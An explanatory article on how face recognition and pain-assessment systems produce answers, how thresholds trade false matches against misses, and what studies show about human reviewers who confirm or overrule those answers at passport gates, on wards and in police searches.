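# When a recognition system and a human operator disagree in identity checks, pain assessment and policing

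## What it means for a system and an operator to disagree

A recognition system is a program that takes an image of a person and produces an answer about who the person is or what state they are in. Border agencies use these systems to check passports, police forces use them to look for suspects, and some hospitals and care homes use them to look for signs of pain in patients who cannot describe it. Usually someone, such as a border officer, a nurse or a constable, uses the output to decide what to do. This person is the operator, and the person in the image is the subject. The system and the operator disagree when the system's output and the operator's own judgement point to different conclusions about the same subject. Three invented cases show how this can happen.

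A woman lays her passport on the reader of an automatic gate and looks into the camera, but the gate stays shut. An officer compares her with the nine-year-old passport photograph and is fairly sure it is her. She is thinner now and wears glasses, but she has the same small scar above her lip.

A nurse on a dementia ward points a tablet at an 86-year-old woman who no longer speaks in sentences. The app gives a score in the "no pain" range. The nurse, who has washed her every morning for a month, thinks her hip hurts because since yesterday she has stiffened whenever he moves her left leg.

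A police van with a camera on its roof is parked in a shopping street. A constable gets an alert on her phone that a passer-by matches a man on the watchlist who failed to appear in court. She stops the passer-by, compares his face with the picture on her phone, and thinks he is a different man because his jaw doesn't match and he looks ten years too young.

### From a photograph to an answer

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the image, then usually straightens, crops and shrinks it. A feature extractor, today a neural network, converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator measures how close two templates are, much like measuring the distance between two points on a map but with many more coordinates,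 and produces a single number called the similarity score. The system reports a match if the score meets a set threshold.

People easily mistake a similarity score for the probability that two images show the same person. Each developer uses its own scale, and the National Academies list some that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the scores of several algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 returned 0.4118, which is a strong match on its scale because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562. This higher score was a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high on the older scale, so an officer would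 be wrong to read it as "a bit more than half sure".

Two photographs can produce a low score because they show different people, or because they show the same person and one is badly out of focus. The National Academies therefore warn against treating a low score as a finding that two people are different. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara describes how one face recognition kiosk after another failed to recognise him at a US airport on his way home. He got through at a kiosk in a corner, where less light reflected off his shaved head. A poor image can also score high against a stranger's face, as Grother shows with a very coarse image of 32 by 24 pixels. Sometimes the software cannot extract a template at all, and the gate stays shut even though there is no score and, strictly speaking, no dispute.

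Operators and algorithms also use different details. According to the National Academies, most algorithms shrink the face to an image between 112 and 256 pixels wide, too coarse to show hair or skin pores. A person with a sharp print can look for a mole or a scar, and a mark that appears in only one of the two photographs may settle whether they show the same person. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, likewise note that people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. A disagreement therefore need not come from carelessness, since the scar over the traveller's lip may have been lost when the gate's software shrank the picture.

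### Verification and identification

The gate in the first scene performs verification, or one-to-one comparison. It compares a live face with the photograph in the passport to answer the National Academies' question, "Are you who you claim to be?" The police van performs identification, or one-to-many comparison. It compares each passing face with every face on a list to answer the question "Is this person known to us?"

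Chance resemblance is more likely in identification than in verification, because a stranger might look like anyone on the list. Edakoth and colleagues point out that identification therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the chance of a false match the same. The owner may have to raise the threshold again as the list grows. The main source of false matches, according to the National Academies, is a search for somebody who is not in the database, and nearly everyone who walks past the van is not in it.

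Police also use a form of identification that gives no yes-or-no answer. In an investigative search, a detective submits a still image, such as one from a shop's camera, and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces in order of score, whether or not the person is in the database. Grother illustrates the effect of adding a score threshold with a search whose two best candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. If the policy is to review up to eight candidates, the operator sees both of these and six weaker ones, but if it is to review only scores above 3.0, she sees only the first, because the second falls short by 0.002.

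An operator who rejects every face on an investigative list is not overruling the system, because the system has not identified any of them as the right person. The disagreement begins when a colleague treats the top candidate as a match.

### What the threshold trades

A false match identifies two different people as the same person, and a false non-match identifies two images of one person as different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The system's owner sets the threshold, in Grother's words, "to implement a policy".

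The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation by Britain's measurement institute, quantifies the trade-off for the software behind the UK's Police National Database. The testers searched about 180,000 reference images for people, only some of whom were in the set.

| Threshold | Person in the database: search finds them | Person not in the database: search returns someone anyway |
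|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more of every thousand people who are in the database. It also raises the share of searches for people not in the database that return a false candidate, from about one in 37 to nearly one in three. These rates are per search of the whole database, so they aren't comparable with the much smaller rates for passport gates, which are per pair of images. Most of the test photographs were good, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that images of different quality may need a different threshold. Error rates at the same threshold also vary between groups. At 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men.

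Better software or better photographs can reduce both errors at once, but changing the threshold reduces one error while increasing the other. This affects how an operator should read a "no". Suppose an agency worries most about impostors. It sets the gate's threshold high, accepts that the gate will turn away some genuine travellers, and posts an officer behind it whose job includes overruling the gate to let them in.

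The ward app in the second scene also has a cut-off. Lowering it makes the app miss fewer patients who are in pain but flag more who are comfortable.

### The two directions of dispute

The system and the operator disagree when one answers yes and the other answers no. At the gate, "yes" means the traveller is the passport's rightful holder. On the ward, it means the patient is in pain. In the street, it means the passer-by is the man on the watchlist. The table shows the consequences when the side that prevails is wrong.

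| Setting | System yes, operator no | System no, operator yes |
|---|---|---|
| Passport gate | System wrong: an impostor enters. Operator wrong: a genuine traveller faces delay or refusal. | System wrong: a genuine traveller faces delay or refusal. Operator wrong: an impostor enters. |
| Dementia ward | System wrong: the patient takes a drug she does not need, with its side effects. Operator wrong: her pain goes untreated. | System wrong: her pain goes untreated. Operator wrong: she takes a drug she does not need. |
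| Police stop | System wrong: an innocent man faces questioning or arrest. Operator wrong: a wanted man walks away. | System wrong: a wanted man walks away. Operator wrong: an innocent man faces questioning or arrest. |

The harm depends on which answer was mistaken, whoever gave it, so the same two harms appear twice in each row. The rows differ in which answer exposes the subject to an adverse action, meaning a step that harms the subject if the judgement behind it is mistaken. At the gate, a "no" leads to refusal of entry, and on the ward it leads staff to withhold pain relief. In the street, a "yes" exposes the subject to adverse action. A rule such as "if in doubt, go with the system" would therefore expose the subject to adverse action at the gate and on the ward when the system's answer is no, and in the street when it is yes.

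The table also doesn't show how much the consequences can vary within a single cell. When a gate wrongly rejects travellers, most lose a few minutes at a desk. But in *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads*, a report from a Canadian technology law clinic, Israel (2020) lists deportation and refoulement (returning people to a country where they face persecution) among the possible results of an error at the border. Israel also estimates that an error rate of 2% across all travellers entering Canada would mean thousands of wrong results a day.

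### Evidential weight and decision authority

"Whose judgement should count?" combines a question about evidential weight with one about decision authority. Evidential weight is how much a judgement should change one's estimate of the facts. Decision authority is the power, under the law or an institution's rules, to decide what happens next. A party's judgement can have great evidential weight even if that party has no decision authority.

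Suppose the ward's rules allow an extra dose of painkiller only if the app's score reaches the cut-off or a doctor orders it. The nurse knows how the patient moved last week and how she moves today, while the app has only a few seconds of video of her face as she lies still. The nurse is very probably the better judge of whether her hip hurts, but he cannot give the dose. His judgement carries the same weight as evidence even though the rules don't let him make the decision, and he can take that evidence to the doctor who can.

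At passport control, by contrast, a human operator often makes the final decision, even though the system would be more accurate if both had only two sharp, recent photographs to compare. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report that many leading systems exceed 99.9% accuracy on standard sets of high-quality images, while the average person errs in 10 to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, depending on the test.

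That arrangement may still be sensible, because an officer can question the traveller, look at a second document and answer for the outcome. But the power to decide does not make her better at comparing faces, so she should still let a strong match sway her judgement of the face. How much it should sway her depends on both sides' error rates, how common impostors are, and whether she had formed her own view before seeing the result, since people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen.

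### What could show who was right

Judging whether either side is right requires a reference standard, something to check its answer against. Identity checks usually have one, because a traveller's identity is a fact that someone can establish later from her fingerprints or the passport office's records. But not every answer gets checked. A traveller whom the gate rejects gets a second look within minutes, whereas an impostor whom it admits may never enter the error statistics. The records can also be wrong. Grother traces some of the high scores between supposedly different people in a database of 12 million police photographs to individuals enrolled under two identities. A tester who trusts the labels will count these correct matches as false.

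Pain cannot be checked in the same way, because it is an experience and the first evidence of it is what the sufferer reports. The woman on the ward can no longer report it reliably, so the app and the nurse both rely on outward signs. If she relaxes after a painkiller, that supports the nurse's judgement, though the drug may only have made her drowsy. A scan showing a broken hip would support him strongly, but a clear scan would not prove that she is free of pain. Any accuracy figure for a pain app therefore measures agreement with a substitute for the patient's own account, often the rating of another observer, who can also be mistaken.

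Whether the passer-by is the man on the watchlist and whether the constable may arrest him are separate questions. Fingerprints taken at the police station can answer the first. The second depends on what she had reason to believe in the street. The law generally requires reasonable grounds for suspicion in England and Wales, and probable cause in the United States. She can therefore lawfully arrest the wrong man if she had good grounds, whereas a hunch is not enough even if he is the wanted man. Suppose she looks from the phone to his face, sees somebody else and lets him go. If he later proves to be the wanted man, the alert was correct about his identity, but that does not show that she had sufficient grounds to arrest him at the time.

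## Estimating which side is more likely to be right

A constable who stops a passer-by after a facial recognition alert has no fingerprints to check, only the alert, her own impression of his face, and perhaps some idea of how often the system's alerts are wrong. Probability theory has a rule for combining these. Constables don't do the calculation during a stop, but the people who write their instructions can do it in advance.

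### The odds calculation

The rule uses odds instead of percentages. If one alert in ten is false, the odds that an alert is false are 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability, here one tenth.

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, state the rule in words: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds describe the case before the new evidence arrives. They rest on the base rate, in this example the share of all alerts that are false, whoever the passer-by is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the alert is false, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alert is true. When there are several pieces of evidence and they are independent of each other, their ratios multiply:

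posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

Suppose one alert in ten is false, and the constable says "different man" in 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones. Her judgement that he is a different man then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds of a false alert from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. The passer-by then shows a driving licence in another name. Nearly every innocent man could do that, and perhaps one wanted man in five, so the licence has a ratio of about 5 and the odds become 40:9, or 82%. If he also looks nervous, the odds barely change, because innocent people look nervous when the police stop them too and the ratio is close to 1.

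Mortera and Dawid note that forensic experts often give a court only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to whoever decides the case. The same division of labour suits recognition systems. A laboratory can measure how often the software and the officers err, but only the police force that runs the van can find out how many of its alerts are false. Whether a court should reason this way is contested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the criticism back to 1971. Even so, a force needs some estimate to decide what its officers should do after an alert.

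### When independence fails

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Among false matches, an error by the system must not make an error by the operator more likely, and the same must hold among true matches. This is rarely the case when the system and the operator look at the same two photographs. If a stranger has a brow and jaw like the wanted man's, the resemblance raises the system's score and also misleads the constable. The operator's judgement is even less independent if they have already seen the system's output.

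Two programs, like a program and a person, can make the same mistake far more often than chance would predict. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) ran searches with ten versions of one face recognition model. The versions had the same design and training images and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In one set of searches, the database held nearly 13,000 people but not the person in the photograph, so every answer was wrong. On average, any two versions ranked the same stranger first in 35% of these searches, compared with about one in 13,000 if they had picked at random.

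When the right person was in the database and the photograph was good, two versions almost always agreed, so agreement between two has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 (100% divided by 35%) in favour of a true match. The measured ratio for agreement among all ten is about 17.5, because all ten agreed on the same stranger in nearly 6% of searches. Assuming independence would give a ratio of about 12,000, since each of the nine versions after the first would multiply the ratio by about 2.8. Pangelinan and colleagues did not test programs of different designs, which might share fewer mistakes.

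The remedy, in Mortera and Dawid's terms, is to assess each later piece of evidence conditionally on the evidence before it. For a human reviewer, the useful figure is how often she can tell two people apart when the system has already mistaken one for the other, rather than how often she can tell apart two random strangers.

### What 801 reviewers caught and missed

Edakoth and colleagues measured that figure in a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They used four commercial algorithms to compare 2,290 good passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, excluding twins. All four algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at the settings used. For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the thresholds at which one in every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs of strangers would count as a match. These four thresholds defined three bands of false matches. The loosest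 band contained pairs that passed the one-in-1,000 threshold but failed the one-in-10,000 threshold, and the strictest contained pairs that passed at one in 100,000 but failed at one in a million.

The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band. They added the three lowest-scoring same-person pairs that still cleared the strictest threshold. The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, without a time limit, using a seven-step scale from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. They saw neither the score nor the algorithm's decision. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

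Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and about 21% in the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true pairs. In the strictest band, reviewers' acceptance rate for false matches also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency that relies on human review therefore can't choose its software from accuracy tables alone.

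The rise from 8.5% to 21% is a selection effect. A loose threshold lets through many pairs of strangers who look only somewhat alike, and an attentive person can spot those. Tightening the threshold removes these pairs first, leaving the false matches that the algorithm rates as most similar. People and algorithms partly agree about which faces look alike, so the remaining pairs are hard for people too.

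A strict threshold still lets far fewer errors through than a loose one, even though reviewers miss a larger share of its false matches. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them let roughly 85 through. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who miss 21% let about two through. But an agency that tightens its threshold would be wrong to assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of false matches as before.

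Some features of the study limit how well its percentages generalize. Nine of every twelve pairs were false, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". The study used only 39 distinct pairs. The photographs were all sharp, frontal and well lit, while images from a street or a shop are worse. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more of the false pairs.

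### What a reviewer's "different" is worth

In the strictest band, reviewers said "different" to 79% of the false matches and to 33% of the true ones. An answer of "different" therefore multiplies the odds of a false match by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 (0.79 / 0.33), and "same" multiplies them by about 0.31 (0.21 / 0.67). The probability that a match is false after either answer depends heavily on what share of reported matches were false to begin with.

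| Share of reported matches that are false | Probability of a false match after "different" | Probability of a false match after "same" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 71% | 24% |
| 90% | 96% | 74% |

In the top row, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 2.4 gives 2.4 to 99, or about 2%. A reviewer there who overrules the system every time she thinks she sees two different people will be wrong about 98 times in 100. In the bottom row, her judgment of "different" is nearly always right, and even when she agrees with the system, the match is probably false.

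These numbers are illustrative, because the researchers chose true matches that were hard to recognise. With ordinary photographs, operators would presumably say "different" for far fewer than a third of true matches, so that answer would be stronger evidence of a false match. If they said it for 5%, the ratio would be about 16, and the 2% in the top row would become 14%. A false match would still be the less likely explanation.

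The threshold affects "same" answers much more than "different" ones. "Same" multiplies the odds of a true match by about 8 in the loosest band but by only about 3 in the strictest, while the ratio for "different" falls only from about 2.8 to about 2.4. An institution that runs a strict threshold should therefore be less reassured by an operator who agrees with the system.

### Why a database search differs from a passport gate

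The rows of the table correspond to real differences between settings. Suppose ten million people pass through an airport's gates, and 1,000 of them are impostors. Some impostors choose a passport whose photograph resembles them, so suppose the gates admit as many as one in ten impostors. There would then be 100 false matches among nearly ten million true ones, or about one in 100,000. At the ratio of 2.4, an officer's impression alone that an admitted traveller looks different would raise the probability of an impostor to about one in 42,000.

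If the gates wrongly reject 1% of genuine travellers, about 100,000 of them end up at the officer's desk, along with 900 impostors. More than 99 in 100 of the people at the desk are therefore who they claim to be, so the woman with the scar above her lip is very likely genuine even before the officer looks at her.

A database search makes one comparison for every face in the database. The system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one pair of strangers in a million would pass the threshold, a single search of those 40 million faces has about 40 expected false matches. If the right man is in the database too, one of the 41 matches is correct. If a reviewer then picks one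 of the 41 at random and says "same", the ratio of about 3 from the strictest band raises the chance that the match is the right man from 2% to about 7%.

The figure of 40 is an average over many searches, and some faces have many more lookalikes than others. Also, only part of the database is relevant to a given search. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. But the direction of the effect is well established. NIST searched databases of 1.6 and 12 million for people who were not in them, and likewise found that a larger database tends to produce higher scores because it contains more people who resemble the one in the photograph.

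The owner of a 40-million-face database who wants to hold false matches down to one search in 1,000 would need a threshold that only one pair of strangers in 40 billion could pass. NIST's own test of database searches has a limit of three false positives per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST*. For one of the test's databases, which has 16 million entries, that is roughly one in five billion comparisons. A "one in a million" figure from a brochure for passport gates therefore can't be applied to a police search. The false matches that survive in a big search are also outside the range of what the 801 volunteers saw, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on them.

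### The top-ranked candidate

A detective who runs an investigative search often looks most closely at the top-ranked face. That face's score is the highest of a great many, so it should be read differently from the score of a single comparison at a gate. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports higher scores in searches than in one-to-one comparisons, for both right and wrong matches. The two photographs of John Lennon reached a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers reach. That is strong evidence at a gate, but a search through 40 million strangers should produce about 20 scores at the one-in-two-million level by chance.

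With good photographs, modern software nearly always ranks the right person first if he is in the database. If he isn't, the top candidate is wrong. The prior odds that the top candidate is the right person therefore depend mainly on how likely the man in the picture was to be in the database, which the detective usually doesn't know.

A score threshold is the usual way to filter out searches for people who aren't in the database, but it works poorly on poor images. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold on good photographs and then searched with images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The threshold rejected more than 98% of searches for people who were in the database. The tiny images needed a threshold of around 0.3, compared with roughly 0.5 for the good ones. Even with a threshold tuned to the tiny images, between 16% and 34% of the accepted searches for people in the database ranked the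 wrong person first.

Two other checks use the ranking instead of the score. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) looked at where the top candidate's other photographs ranked. If a stranger's photograph comes first because of a chance likeness, such as a similar beard or the same lighting, the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower. The researchers ran each search twice, once with the right person in the database and once without. When the top two photographs were of the same person, the right person was in the database in about 85% of searches. Since the two kinds of search were equally common, this gives a likelihood ratio of 85 to 15, or nearly 6. A detective who had put the chance that the suspect was in the database at 10% should then raise it to about 39%. The 85% comes from police photographs of white women and would differ for other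 databases.

The second check is whether all ten versions in Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment agreed. On the 14-by-14-pixel images, all ten named the same person in 28% to 46% of searches where the right person was in the database, and in about 2% to 3% of those where he was absent. Even on images this poor, unanimity was therefore roughly 15 to 22 times as common when he was present. Disagreement tells the detective much less, because the versions usually disagree on such images even when the right person is in the database. All of these tests used photographs of Black men, artificial blurring or shrinking, and at most about 13,000 people. A database of millions gives the versions more chances to agree on the same lookalike.

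The size of the database also affects witnesses, who never see the system's score. Police often place the candidate's photograph in a lineup among photographs of people known to be innocent, and ask a witness whether she recognises anyone. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise a man's face by sorting photographs of him, and then showed them six photographs one at a time. In some lineups, the man was replaced by the top-ranked stranger from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The students picked the stranger in 8% of lineups when he came from the smallest database, 9% when he came from the middle one and 20% when he came from the largest. When the right man was in the lineup, they picked him a little over half the time.

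When a witness picks out the candidate, the odds of a true match therefore rise nearly sevenfold with the smallest database and less than threefold with the largest. Her evidence is not independent of the search, even though she relies on her own memory and doesn't know about the software, because the search selected a face that resembles the one she remembers. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger databases make witnesses more confident in a wrong choice, but the evidence for this is weak, because confidence with the largest database was clearly higher than with the middle one but not reliably higher than with the smallest.

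Professional examiners face a similar difficulty. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Clothier and others in which more accurate software made the examiners' task harder because its lists contained more convincing wrong faces. The examiners chose the right person less often when he was on the list and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't.

### Averaging a person's rating with a machine's

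An answer of "same" or "different" doesn't record how sure the operator was. If the operator gives a rating instead, an institution could average it with the system's similarity score, which is already a kind of rating. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), a study from NIST and the University of Texas at Dallas, tested when this average is more accurate than the better of the two alone.

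Their measure of accuracy is the area under the curve. The curve plots the share of same-person pairs that a judge accepts as matches against the share of different-person pairs she accepts, as the cut-off between "same" and "different" moves along the rating scale. The area is the probability that the judge rates a random pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a random pair of different people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Saying "different" often out of caution does not lower a judge's score, as long as her ratings put the pairs in the right order.

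The main test had 84 pairs and 73 participants, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Each participant had 30 seconds per pair and rated it from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people), without seeing the machine's answer. The researchers then rescaled the machine's scores to the same range and averaged them with each participant's ratings. If the machine's value for a pair was 2 and the participant's rating was 5, the combined rating was 3.5, which leans towards "different".

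The closer a person was to the machine in accuracy, the more the pair gained from averaging their judgments. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule. The machine scored 0.947 alone, and averaging could improve on that with people who scored as low as 0.855. With most people who scored lower, the average was less accurate than the machine alone.

The researchers used this to build a selective rule, which averages the two ratings if the person's area is within 0.092 of the machine's and otherwise uses the machine's rating alone. It averaged 0.969, compared with 0.962 for averaging everyone with the machine and 0.947 for the machine alone. The difference between the first two is small, but when everyone was averaged with the machine, about a quarter of the combinations fell below the machine alone, and the worst reached only 0.874.

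In a second test, with 184 people, 20 difficult pairs and a newer machine, averaging everyone gave a mean of 0.944, below the machine's 0.958. The selective rule reached 0.975. But the limit that worked best was 0.188, about twice the 0.092 from the first test, so an agency can't just adopt 0.092. Phillips and colleagues also chose each limit because it gave the best result on the same data they reported, which probably makes the selective rule look somewhat better than it is. Their machines date from 2015 and 2017. To apply the rule, an agency would have to test every operator on pairs with known answers, using its own software and the kind of photographs it handles.

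The proximal accuracy rule applies to plain averaging, which gives each judge half the weight however poor one of them is, so a bad judge can make the combined judgement less accurate than the good judge's alone. The rule is compatible with the odds calculation, which weights each judgement by its measured error rates. Even a weak judge adds something in that calculation, and an operator who is barely better than chance gets a ratio near 1 and has little effect. Averaging is cruder, but it needs no estimate of the base rate.

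### Evidence the system never saw

The most useful evidence in a dispute is often something other than the faces that the software and the reviewer both judge, partly because its errors have different causes. A lookalike can fool both the software and the reviewer, but he doesn't affect a shift log from a workplace three states away. Such evidence is nearly independent of the face comparisons, as the odds calculation requires, so its likelihood ratio counts almost in full.

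Suppose a search and a careful review leave a 90% chance that a candidate is the man in a shop's video in Florida. The odds that he is somebody else are then 1 to 9. His phone company's records put his phone in North Carolina at the time. One would expect this if he is innocent, but a guilty man might also have left his phone at home, say one time in ten. The records are therefore about 10 times as likely if he is innocent, which raises the odds that the match is false to 10 to 9, slightly better than even. Now suppose that his employer's till log and a colleague also place him at work that afternoon. Perhaps half of all innocent men could offer similar evidence, compared with one guilty man in 1,000, a ratio of 500. Even without the phone records, this evidence would multiply the original odds by 500, making them 500 to 9, a 98% chance that the match is false.

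Such checks are a small burden compared with a wrongful arrest. Officers from Jacksonville arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, after a false match. Biometric Update reports his complaint that nobody had tried to find out whether he was even in Florida. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a crime committed when she was eight months pregnant. Argueta and colleagues note that the victim's description of the culprit didn't mention a pregnancy.

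An old photograph can't show a recent injury, so a scar that appears only in the newer image is weak evidence against a match. A scar that is plain in the older image but missing from the newer one is strong evidence against a match, provided that both images are sharp enough to show it and make-up or surgery is unlikely. A shared scar can be even stronger evidence in favour of a match. Say one impostor in 200 would happen to have the same small mark above the lip as the woman in the passport photograph, and nine genuine holders in ten would still show it. The mark is then 180 times as likely to be seen on a genuine holder as on an impostor. Even if a warning about stolen passports had raised the share of impostors among rejected travellers to half, an officer who saw the scar could be more than 99% sure that the passport belonged to the traveller.

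Outside evidence can also expose a mistake that no comparison of faces would reveal. In another Jacksonville case that Biometric Update describes, a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs that he had copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The search led police to the stranger, and they arrested him. The photographs did show him, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer would have confirmed the match. The police needed evidence about who had sent the pictures.

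## How people judge after seeing the system's answer

The 801 volunteers who reviewed face pairs for Edakoth and colleagues never saw the algorithm's decision, but operators at work usually do. A passport officer knows the gate stayed shut before she looks at the traveller, and a constable gets an alert before she finds the man in the crowd. Experiments that imitate this situation repeatedly find that people accept many of the system's wrong answers and overturn some of its right ones. Often the same people make both mistakes.

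Accepting a system's wrong answers is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow its output when other evidence should count against it. The opposite mistake is disuse, giving too little weight to an aid that is usually right. Because people make both mistakes, trusting the system more reduces disuse but increases automation bias, and trusting it less does the reverse. An operator improves on the system only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong.

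### From candidate lists to yes-or-no answers

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, describe a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues in which commercial software searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most similar to the one in each photograph. Participants had to pick out the right person or reject the whole list. They picked the right person from only 45% of the lists that included him, and rejected only 45% of the lists that didn't. Students got more than half of the trials wrong, and so did passport officers who used such software every day.

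Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces, each with a label supposedly from a face recognition system. The label was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. People judged most accurately when the label was right and less accurately when it was wrong or unresolved, even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that participants in the same study relied on the labels more after a round in which every label was right and they got feedback on their performance. They then made more mistakes when wrong labels followed.

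Howard and colleagues (2020) used twelve pairs and labels that were right half the time, so the labels could not help anyone tell two people apart. Participants' ratings of each pair still moved towards the label, whether it was right or wrong. In effect, the labels shifted the point at which people were willing to say "same".

Both studies used invented systems much less accurate than real ones, and neither measured how well participants judged without help. Carragher and Hancock addressed both problems in five experiments. In the first, British volunteers judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more with the system's answer, "same" or "different", below the question. A control group saw only a message that the computer was offline. The answers came from a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly. The researchers reversed its answers for the pairs whose scores were closest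 to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to err. They told participants how often the system would be right and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

The system was right on 97.6% of pairs. The 53 people who saw its answers improved from 75.5% alone to 83.5%, while the control group stayed at about 75%. If they had copied all of the system's answers, they would have scored another 14 percentage points higher.

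In a later experiment, a system that was right on only 54.8% of pairs neither helped nor harmed its users. The result was the same when the researchers told participants only that the system would be right on "most" trials. People therefore seem able to notice, at least roughly, when an aid is poor.

The last experiment placed one system's errors on face pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly alone. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, so the difficulty of the faces does not fully explain why people miss them. Participants also overruled many of the system's right answers.

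In the 2024 follow-up by Carragher and colleagues, 160 American volunteers averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% when they saw the answers of a system that was right on 95% of pairs. Individual assisted scores varied widely. Fifteen participants got all 40 assisted pairs right, and another 22 made one mistake. A further 37 scored exactly 95%, including eight who accepted every answer and eight who corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two of its right answers.

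In the follow-up, 130 participants said before the assisted half that they trusted the system to help them, and 30 said they did not. The trusting group gained more accuracy overall but caught only 53% of the system's errors, compared with 67% in the distrustful group. Both groups had got about 78% of comparable pairs right without the system's answers. The comparison is tentative because each person saw only two system errors and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

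### Two, five and ten seconds

Operators often have little time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. To test how time pressure affects reliance on a system, they showed 129 American volunteers 78 pairs of faces, half of them matches, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

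When the viewing time ended, the faces disappeared. The participant answered "same" or "different" and added "definitely", "probably" or "guess". The system's answer then appeared, and the participant gave a final judgement without seeing the faces again. The researchers told everyone, truthfully, that the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs. The system made two errors at each viewing time, one on a matching pair and one on a pair of different people.

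| Viewing time | Correct before the system's answer | Correct after it | Judgements reversed | Relative fall in accuracy where the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The figures for accuracy before the system's answer follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The system's answers raised accuracy at every viewing time, by 14.8 points at 2 seconds and 12.2 at 10 seconds, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reversed their judgements more often at 2 seconds than at 10. This is partly because they made more mistakes at first when they had less time to look, and so disagreed with an accurate system more often.

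When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate at every viewing time. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make this worse. The percentages were in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and two errors per viewing time are too few to settle the question. The study shows that people rely on the system more when rushed, but it does not show that they accept more of its errors.

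An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant effect of time pressure, although its sample was large and its results followed the predicted pattern. The researchers suspect that the test, the short Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, was too easy for the system to add much, and they chose harder pairs for the second experiment. Their explanation is plausible, but the effect has reached significance in only one of the two experiments.

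The double failure is much clearer than the effect of time. Participants' final answers were right 78.9% of the time on average, while the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have rejected about one in seven of its right answers.

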